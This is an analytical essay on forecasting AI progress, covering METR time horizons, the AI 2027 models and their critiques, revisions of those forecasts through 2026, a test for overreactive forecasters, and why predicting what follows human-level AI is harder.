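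$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person takes to do the task, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is eight hours and $\beta$ is 1, the AI succeeds at 89% of one-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 11% of 64-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is two hours in this example. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that it comes from the same curve. The AI usually needs far less time than a person.

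To estimate a doubling time, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a log scale and fits a straight line. In 2025 it found that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, growing 3.3 times a year. The few models from 2024 and 2025 suggested a doubling every three and a half months. In January 2026 METR revised the test, dropping flawed tasks and raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new version, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts recent growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing that developers use.

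The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes some odd features of the measure. The people METR timed on long tasks seem to have been more skilled than those it timed on short ones, which would make recent growth look slower than it was. An AI that improves on short tasks can even get a lower horizon, because the added successes can make the fitted curve steeper and shift the point where it crosses 50% toward shorter tasks. Long tasks are also expensive to build and time, so METR may have to stop measuring just when forecasters most need to know whether the trend is speeding up.

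### From a horizon to a date

The simplest way to get a date from the trend is to choose the horizon an AI would need and count the doublings needed to reach it. The *AI 2027* modellers did this for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI company's programming 30 times as fast and as cheaply as its staff. A computational physicist who writes as titotal criticised their model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025).

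The modellers started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of four and a half months. Eli Lifland, a forecaster in the group, thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of work. Another forecaster chose a month and a half. Each gave a probability of about 40% to exponential growth and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, $n$ doublings take:

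$$t_n = T_0\,\frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{0.1}$$

$T_0$ is the initial doubling time. Counting 167 hours of work to the month, and leaving out any help that AI gives to AI research, the waits are:

| Horizon required | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

The two forecasters' required horizons differed by a factor of 80. That difference shifts the forecast date by 28 months on the exponential curve but only eight on the superexponential one. The superexponential curve reaches infinity after 45 months, so it reaches any horizon a forecaster requires before then. As titotal pointed out, the starting horizon hardly matters on this curve either. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes delays reaching ten years of work by only eight months.

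Early data can't show whether the exponential or the superexponential curve is right. After one year, they give horizons of about 95 and 115 minutes, respectively, a difference well within METR's margin of error. After three years, they give 64 hours and about five years of work. Similarly, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points and found that they matched about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 and the other reached a few months of work.

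The model also matched the past poorly. It included a speedup of research from AI that had already begun and would keep growing. When titotal ran that part backwards, it put the pace of research in 2022 at about 0.6 times the 2024 rate, compared with 1.1 times in 2025. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools had made progress only 3–30% faster. The group had also widely shared a graph, on which it plotted new results, that did not come from the model.

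Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted that the graph was unrepresentative, dropped one of the arguments for the superexponential curve, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He kept the curve, arguing that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. He also argued that forecasters should include important influences even without data on them, and that his model was the least bad one available. An updated version had medians of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of superhuman coders, but still gave a 25–40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027.

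According to *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, much of this dispute is about how closely a model needs to match past data. I. J. Good had only an argument and a hunch in 1965, so nobody criticized him for not fitting a curve to data. The AI 2027 simulation has many settings, which makes it look like stronger evidence than a hunch, but titotal showed that a few judgements produced most of its answer. That is a good reason to treat the date as the informed opinion of Lifland and his colleagues, but not to expect a later one, because the same data fit slow and fast curves equally well.

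### The model's second version

In December 2025 the group replaced its model. The new one forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its programmers than stop using AI for programming. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate how the time horizon grows with "effective compute", which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software.
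2. Choose the horizon an Automated Coder needs, which fixes how much effective compute it needs.
3. Project the growth of computing, research staff and software efficiency, including the help that AI gives to research.
4. Find the date when effective compute reaches the required level, and repeat with many different settings to get a range.

With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder if growth was superexponential and September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model gave December 2031, five years after the earlier date. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the programming. The old model had left out that software improvements get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. Slower projected growth in computing and staff added about a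 year, and so did counting the computing that experiments use. Changes to other settings, mostly about the time horizon, added the last year. The group said that corrections to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had.

The forecast date still depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo's settings gave about 2029, but switching from superexponential to exponential growth gave 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the group's model has 33 settings, and that the one controlling this acceleration can alone move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight settings and doesn't use time horizons. Readers can more easily see what determines a simpler model's result, though it isn't necessarily more accurate.

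The forecasters also adjust the model's dates before publishing their own. With Lifland's settings, the model gave late 2030, but he put his own median at mid-2032 to allow for mistakes he had not found and for possible shortages of training data. He had also chosen a later date in 2025, when the model gave December 2028 and he said 2030. His 90th percentile was 2085. The group's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long as it has so far. METR's data start in 2019, so in 2025 that rule supported extending the trend to about 2031.

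### Grading by pace

In early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario by asking how fast the real world was moving through it. If something takes $m$ months from publication in the scenario and $a$ months in reality, the pace is:

$$\text{pace} = \frac{m}{a}$$

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading company reaches $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months, so by this simple measure its valuation grew at 2/6, or about 33%, of the scenario's pace.

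Other measures gave very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a software-fixing test, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph. Anyone grading a forecast therefore has to choose which version to compare with events.

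Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing and would otherwise have made up nearly half the estimate. Averaging the 15 directly gives 75%. Giving computing less weight is sensible, since they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. In July 2026, with more data, they revised the estimate to about 75%, and in August they put it at 70–90%.

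If progress runs at a fraction of the scenario's pace, dividing the scenario's timings by that fraction gives new dates. The scenario's year of rapid change runs from about 21 to about 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that becomes 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it becomes August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, which moved the 65% range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

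Stretching the dates works only if the scenario is wrong about speed alone, and some of the shortfall came from a wrong starting point. The AI Futures Project said it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. A grade based on the original estimate makes progress look slow even if AI improved as fast as the group expected.

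The grade for 2025 also covered the least unusual part of the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of its descriptions matched events, such as AI agents that were impressive but unreliable. They admitted that at least one, about companies writing rules for how their models should behave, was already true when they published it. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead, but the actual lead was at most about two months. These results don't test the main claim, that progress will speed up sharply once AI does the research.

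### Earlier dates in 2026

During 2026 the group moved its dates for an Automated Coder forward twice:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods and evidence |

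The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that in April Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also cut the horizon he required from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The best model's 80% horizon was then about an hour and a half. With simple exponential growth, three years of work was 12 doublings away, or 66 months at the old pace, and one year of work was 10.4 doublings away, or 42 months at the new pace. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the 24-month difference comes from the doubling time, which can be checked against METR's data. The rest comes from his revised view of the horizon required, and there is no data yet to test that.

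By August the group had looked for methods that did not depend on choosing a horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to use the coding speed-up, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They assumed that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The speed-up minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

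Estimates of the present speed-up differ greatly, and so do the dates they give:

| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Date, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (the low end of a METR study) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 (average in a survey of Anthropic's staff) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

METR thought its study was biased downwards, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff may be biased the other way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI had the same effect as making employees four times as fast at everything.

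The group's third method uses AI companies' revenue. In the simple version the group described in December, the leading companies earned about $20 billion a year and revenue grew 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, or most of the world economy, in six years, around the end of 2031. The more elaborate August versions of all three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, and Lifland and colleagues found this agreement somewhat encouraging. I don't count it as three independent confirmations, because the same people chose the settings and the three methods shared the rest of the model.

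The forecasters' ranges were still very wide. Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

In November METR published an estimate that changed the group's forecasts far more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made the estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay METR.

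METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

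Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that people who see only the released models could explain the index scores as a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. That explanation fails when the unreleased models are included.

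A doubled pace requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that faster software improvement has to make up for training computation that is not growing any faster, so software must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing for experiments. If labour $L$ and experimental computing $C$ matter equally, then:

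$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{1/2}C^{1/2}$$

Researchers must then work four to nine times as fast to make software progress two to three times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve. The required speed-up depends heavily on the labour exponent, which nobody has measured well. To make software progress 2.5 times as fast, researchers would need a speed-up of about six if the exponent is 0.5, but less than four if it is 0.7.

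Within days, the AI Futures Project changed its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given only a 50% chance of such an AI before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028.

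METR's report was their biggest single reason. They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and less than three months earlier even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. Taking 80% of METR's extra pace as AI's contribution shows how much depends on which estimate is right:

| METR's estimate of the pace | Pace due to AI alone |
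|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | 1.08 |
| 1.4 (other developers' models included) | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 |
| 2.9 (highest analysis) | 2.52 |

Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year. If the 1.4x estimate is right, the actual speed-up was only slightly above that range. The new forecast therefore relies on METR having correctly weighed evidence that almost nobody else can see. METR's staff are well qualified to do that, but their judgment is a weaker basis for a forecast than published data.

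Lifland and colleagues estimated new dates in several ways. In one, they kept only the model runs in which AI's speed-up matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This uses the new evidence, but it relies on a small group of runs that were very unlikely under the model, and those runs may have reached a 1.7-fold speed-up for the wrong reasons. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and I think their agreement with one another supports the change better than the filtered runs do.

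Lifland and colleagues calculated an acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario they had graded as too fast. Their December corrections had pushed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder about two years later by lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research. If METR is right, the cruder model's estimate of that speedup was closer. Adding diminishing returns was still correct, but fixing a real mistake can make a forecast worse if other errors had been cancelling it out.

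### When revision counts against a forecaster

Frequently revising a forecast is a fault only if the probabilities move more than the evidence justifies, though critics often treat changing dates as proof that the forecaster is guessing.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin found a way to test this without knowing what the evidence was. They measure uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. A sound forecaster's probability already allows for any change they expect to make, so the squared changes should, on average, add up to the fall in uncertainty:

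$$E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-p_{t-1})^2\right] = E\left[p_0(1-p_0)-p_T(1-p_T)\right]$$

A forecaster might give 30%, 50%, 25%, 45% and 80% in successive updates on whether AI will take over a company's programming by the end of 2028. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.0625, 0.04 and 0.1225, which total 0.265. Uncertainty fell by only 0.05, from 0.21 to 0.16. The two amounts should be equal on average, so a total about five times the drop in uncertainty suggests that this forecaster overreacts to news.

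Now suppose another forecaster moves from 30% to 80% in ten steps of five points. The squared changes total only 0.025, half the fall in uncertainty, so this forecaster looks too slow to react.

A single series of forecasts is weak evidence about a forecaster's judgement, though. A sound forecaster might give an event a 10% chance and then learn whether it happened, which reduces uncertainty by 0.09 either way. If the event happened, the squared change in the forecast is 0.9², or 0.81, and the forecaster seems to have overreacted ninefold. If it didn't, the squared change is 0.01, and the forecaster seems to have underreacted ninefold. The average squared change is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, which equals the reduction in uncertainty. Only many series on different questions can separate bad judgement from luck, and questions about AI tend to be correlated.

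A single change from 50% can't fail the test, because the square of the change always equals the fall in uncertainty. Kokotajlo's August forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 was 50%, so the test can't show whether his November revision was too large. Testing the group's whole record would require probabilities for the same event at each update, but the group mostly reports medians, and its main milestone changed from a superhuman coder to an Automated Coder and then to an AI researcher.

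Kokotajlo made one mistake that readers can see without calculation. In December 2025 he wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates, that he would update in one to three months, and that he expected to move towards "somewhat shorter timelines". If he expected that, he should have moved already. He moved his median about a year and a half earlier in April, and earlier again in August, which looks more like reacting too slowly than overreacting to news.

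In the same post he named evidence that would change his mind, which makes his later revisions easier to judge. AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would point to earlier dates, and growing twofold or less would point to later ones. The leading companies' revenue had already more than tripled by July, so his move to an earlier date in August was consistent with what he had said.

### Two earlier forecasts of the same kind

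In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published an earlier year-by-year scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". Kokotajlo and colleagues say he got many things wrong but correctly predicted AI systems that reason in steps, gains from letting models use more computing to answer a question, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. These were much harder to foresee than most of what *AI 2027* predicted for 2025. But he and his co-authors compiled this list themselves, and people paid attention to his later scenario partly because the earlier one had done well. He also says he wrote the earlier scenario almost entirely from intuition, so its successes are evidence for his judgement and not for the group's models.

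Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He expected the computation used in training and the efficiency of algorithms each to grow about threefold a year, or about tenfold together. An audit a year later found this roughly right, with individual models within about a factor of three of the trend, equivalent to half a year of progress. A scorecard from mid-2026 rated three of his eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

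The prediction marked wrong was that open-source AI would fade, since the best open models were only three to six months behind. A lenient grader could point out that the very best models are still proprietary, as he expected. He also got no credit on the scorecard for revenue. He had sketched a rate of about $100 billion a year by 2026, and the most generous estimate that spring was about $60 billion, but the companies passed his figure in July.

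Aschenbrenner's main prediction, that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, is still open. The AI Futures Project now expects much the same by that year, but the two forecasts are not independent, because Aschenbrenner and the project's Kokotajlo both came from OpenAI and drew on many of the same trends.

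## Why human-level AI may be easier to forecast than what follows

Kurzweil, Vinge and the AI Futures Project forecast both when human-level AI will arrive and what will happen afterward. Many people who take forecasts of its arrival seriously put much less trust in forecasts of what follows. Their reasons vary in quality and support different conclusions. For example, a reason to doubt a predicted date for superintelligence may not be a reason to doubt a description of its effects, and vice versa.

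### People as proof and as yardstick

Human brains show that human-level intelligence is possible. Chalmers (2010), a philosopher of mind, argues in *The Singularity* that since the brain is a machine, engineers should eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. He also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic can reply that the brain is not wholly mechanical, or that evolution needed enormous luck. Chalmers finds little evidence that the brain does anything a machine could not copy, though he does not consider the matter settled.

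People show that human-level intelligence is possible, but nobody can point to a mind far above that level. Chalmers concedes that people might already be as intelligent as a system can be, or that there may be no easy way to get from minds like ours to more intelligent ones, but he finds both ideas implausible. Chess programs have disproved both for one skill. They long ago surpassed human players and are arguably close to perfect play, according to *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), an article about measuring chess skill.

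The human example also supports forecasts slightly above human level. Once a program matches a person, faster hardware will make it think faster than any person, which Vinge calls "weak superhumanity". At a million times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. "Strong superhumanity" means a mind that is better as well as faster. Vinge asks whether a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind, and there is no example of the strong kind to study.

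The brain has been much more useful for showing that human-level AI is possible than for predicting when it will arrive. Estimates of the brain's computing speed differ by a factor of 100,000, and Cotra's estimates of the computation needed for training covered 17 powers of ten. Comparison with people is most useful when AI is close to human level, because anyone can then give a person and a machine the same task and compare the results.

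That comparison stops working near expert level. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years, so the test can measure little further progress. METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so it can't cover tasks that no person can do.

Chess shows a way round this. The Elo rating system compares players with one another, and the stronger player's expected share of the points depends only on the gap $d$ between their ratings:

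$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A 100-point gap in chess ratings predicts that the higher-rated player will score 64%. *Depth of Satisficing* reports that more than 20,000 people have ratings above 2200, the threshold for "master", and only 45 are above 2700. The scale can extend beyond the best human players because programs can play each other. If each new version of a program scores 64% against the previous one, the tenth new version will be rated 1,000 points above the original and should score 99.7% against it.

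Ratings like these need quick contests with a clear winner. Mathematics and programming also allow quick, clear scoring, since a computer can check a proof or time a piece of code without an expert's opinion. Famous unsolved problems extend the scale beyond human ability, but unevenly, because nobody knows how hard a problem is until someone solves it. Foreign policy advice takes years to produce results, and experts disagree about them, so people would struggle to tell slightly superhuman advice from vastly superhuman advice. The lack of a yardstick is therefore a serious problem for forecasts of superhuman judgement, but a smaller one for forecasts of superhuman mathematics.

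### Errors that carry over

A forecast of what follows human-level AI depends on human-level AI arriving, so it inherits any mistake about that and adds its own. The physicist Michael Nielsen works through the arithmetic in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity*. He multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(C) = P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\times P(C\mid B)$$

$A$ is the arrival of human-level AI within 100 years. $B$ is that these machines rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent, and $C$ is that this changes the world beyond recognition. Nielsen gives the range he thinks a reasonable person could hold for each:

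| Step | Most sceptical | Most enthusiastic |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within 100 years | 10% | 90% |
| Rapid self-improvement, given human-level AI | 10% | 90% |
| Transformed world, given self-improvement | 20% | 90% |
| All three | 0.2% | 73% |

The sceptic's and the enthusiast's estimates differ by a factor of nine for human-level AI and by a factor of about 365 for the transformed world. Nielsen rules out more extreme estimates because they would imply an understanding of minds that nobody has. He also mentions a 1960 experiment in which people who were certain they could spell a word spelled it correctly only 80% of the time.

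A reader objected that the number of steps is arbitrary. For example, someone could split the last step by adding a separate one for whether superintelligent machines will take any interest in the physical world. If each half then gets 20–90%, the range for the original step becomes 4–81%. Nielsen replied that the equation is an identity, so splitting a step cannot change the answer. He is right about the mathematics, but people who fill in a plausible number for every step will still get a lower answer just by listing more steps. To stay consistent, someone who gives the whole step 20% must give each half about 45%.

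Overconfidence also compounds. If each of the three steps has a 70% chance but a forecaster gives each one 90%, the forecast for human-level AI will be 20 points too high and the forecast for the transformed world 39 points too high (73% instead of 34%). Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but forecasters who are too optimistic about one step are often too optimistic about the next.

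The error inherited from forecasting human-level AI shrinks as that event gets closer. If human-level AI arrives, its probability becomes 100%, and Nielsen's range for the probability of a transformed world becomes 2–81%. The ends of that range differ by a factor of about 40 instead of 365, but the range is still too wide to plan around.

### People may slow it down or stop it

A trend in computing can continue only if people let it. Vinge thought they would have no choice, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country which banned the next advance would merely ensure that someone else got it first. Chalmers instead qualifies every step of his argument with "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of desire to go on, and active prevention. He says that nothing within AI research can rule these out.

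Governments could stop AI before or after it reaches human level, but they become more likely to intervene as it grows more capable, because people respond more strongly to machines they can see than to warnings. Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving by some date if nobody intervenes, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it from arriving by then. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. Much of the uncertainty is then about politics, and knowing more about AI would not remove it.

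Intervention also makes forecasts hard to score. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI progress. If companies or governments do slow it, nobody will learn whether the forecast was sound. A forecast of disaster may turn out wrong because people believed it and acted to prevent the disaster.

### Vinge's wall and the chess player

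Vinge made the most sweeping claim about the limits of foresight when he described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each change has to be tested in the real world. People can test possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He concluded that minds that could do this much faster than people would be as different from us as we are from other animals.

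Vinge had encountered this problem as a novelist. The article *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI, quotes his account of trying to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the idea, telling him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Brand's *Non-Singularity scenarios* reports that in a later talk about futures without a singularity, Vinge still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome and that what lay beyond it was unknowable.

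But Vinge himself makes some predictions about the world after the singularity. He predicts that superhuman minds will exchange information far faster than speech allows, and that they may copy and merge parts of themselves. If nobody could know anything about that world, nobody could prepare for it, because they couldn't tell whether a given preparation would help or harm. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists problems that people may have to deal with, including takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, new weapons, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. Such a list can be useful even if nobody can forecast how people will handle each problem.

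A narrower version of Vinge's claim holds up much better. Anyone who could predict every move that IBM's Deep Blue would make could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers played worse than it did, so they could not have predicted all its moves, but they still knew that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that as people become more confident in a program's strength, they become surer of the result and less sure of the next move, which Arbital calls Vingean uncertainty.

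Predicting the result of a game can be far easier than predicting the moves. If a program makes 40 moves in a game and has 20 options each time, there are about 10⁵² possible sequences of its moves. Someone with no idea which sequence it will choose can still expect it to score 99% against a player rated 800 points lower.

Arbital uses a thought experiment to show where this confidence comes from. Suppose a player assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents. But if Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, the player should expect a worse result, because the move is probably a good one, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The player knows that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to winning,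 and no list of move probabilities contains that information.

The two versions of the claim therefore rule out different forecasts:

| Forecast | Vinge's strong claim | Vingean uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| When greater-than-human AI will arrive | Possible | Possible |
| Whether it will achieve a goal that people know it has | Ruled out | Possible, if it is capable enough |
| That it will use energy and materials efficiently | Ruled out | Possible |
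| Which inventions or plans it will use | Ruled out | Ruled out in detail |
| What the world will be like if nobody knows its goals | Ruled out | Mostly ruled out |

Even under the narrower version, people can make few of the forecasts they most want. Deep Blue's programmers could state exactly the goal they gave it, while developers today understand the aims of the AI systems they train much less well. Arbital argues that people could recognise good engineering without knowing its purpose, for example if they found superconducting cables in an alien machine. Such reasoning helps people predict general features of a superintelligence's behaviour, but it would not show whether people will be free or prosperous.

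Chess also has only two sides, and we can confidently predict the winner only if one is much stronger than the other. If several superintelligent systems with conflicting goals exist at once, the outcome may be as hard to predict as their individual actions.

### Goertzel's scenarios

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who supports work on human-level AI, responded to Kurzweil and his critic McDermott in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). According to Proulx's (2007) summary, Goertzel takes the singularity seriously as a hypothesis but thinks Kurzweil is too confident about it. Kurzweil gave probabilities and expected dates, but Goertzel also wanted confidence intervals because people tend to be overconfident.

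He treated Kurzweil's plan to scan and emulate the brain as one route to human-level AI and suggested another that might be quicker. Developers could put learning programs into virtual worlds such as Second Life, perhaps as talking parrots, and let them learn language from thousands of human users. Today's AI did not come from virtual parrots, but he was right more generally, because programs learned language from the writing of huge numbers of people long before anyone could emulate a human brain.

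For the longer term, Goertzel preferred a set of scenarios to a single forecast. His nine categories include steady incremental progress, a dead end and several kinds of singularity. In some of these, AI systems work closely with human society. Scenarios suit a period in which one early difference, such as who controls the first superintelligence, could change everything afterwards. But a list of nine possibilities without probabilities is almost impossible to prove wrong. To make scenarios testable, a forecaster also has to say how likely each one is and what an early sign of it would be.

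### Chalmers's separate steps

Chalmers treats the step to human level and the steps beyond it as separate claims. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and by "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
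3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. He therefore allows more time for human-level AI than for the steps beyond it. This seems to contradict the usual view, but each later period starts only when the previous step has happened, and each later step needs an assumption that the brain and evolution do not support.

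The step from AI to AI+ needs what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. If emulation, Kurzweil's preferred route, had worked, developers would still have needed to speed up the copies, modify them or learn from them to get further. Machine learning is more promising because developers can improve the learning method and train for longer. They are building AI this way, which is a good reason to expect progress to continue past human level.

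To get from AI above human level (AI+) to AI far above it (AI++), Chalmers assumes that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But he also considers gains that halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, which would never add up to more than about 21%. Nobody had evidence in 2010 to choose between these cases, and estimating how strongly AI speeds up its own improvement is still the hardest part of any forecast beyond human level.

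Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, because he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. AI has progressed much faster than he expected, which counts against his judgement about timing but hardly tests his claims about what would happen after human-level AI.

### Where "human level" is

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, in an article published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Chalmers's paper defines all three, but its comparison with a mouse still treats intelligence as a single scale. If machines are far ahead of people in one ability and behind in another, there may be no date when they reach human level.

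Early researchers underestimated this problem. According to a 1983 account quoted by Open Philanthropy, some of them believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior". Chess programs later beat the world champion but could do little else. AI's abilities are still very uneven in 2026. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, but that spring the best model was 80% reliable only on software tasks that would take a skilled person about three hours or less. Goertzel preferred the term "artificial general intelligence" partly because "human level" is hard to define.

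Small changes in the definition of human-level AI can matter more than years of progress. Suppose there are 20 mental abilities, each with an independent 95% chance that AI will match people at it by a certain date. AI then has a 92% chance of matching people at 18 or more of them by that date, but only a 36% chance of matching them at all 20. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the automation of all occupations 69 years later than the automation of all tasks, while Kurzweil puts only 16 years between human-level AI and the singularity. Such large disagreement about where human level lies makes it hard to trust forecasts up to that level more than forecasts beyond it.

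The order of events is uncertain too. *How long until human-level AI* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) found that experts disagreed strongly about both the order and the timing of key milestones. Chalmers pointed out that an intelligence explosion does not require general intelligence, only an ability that improves itself, such as programming, and other abilities that improve along with it. A system could therefore start improving AI rapidly while it was still worse than people at many ordinary tasks, and the developments expected to follow human-level AI would begin before it arrived.

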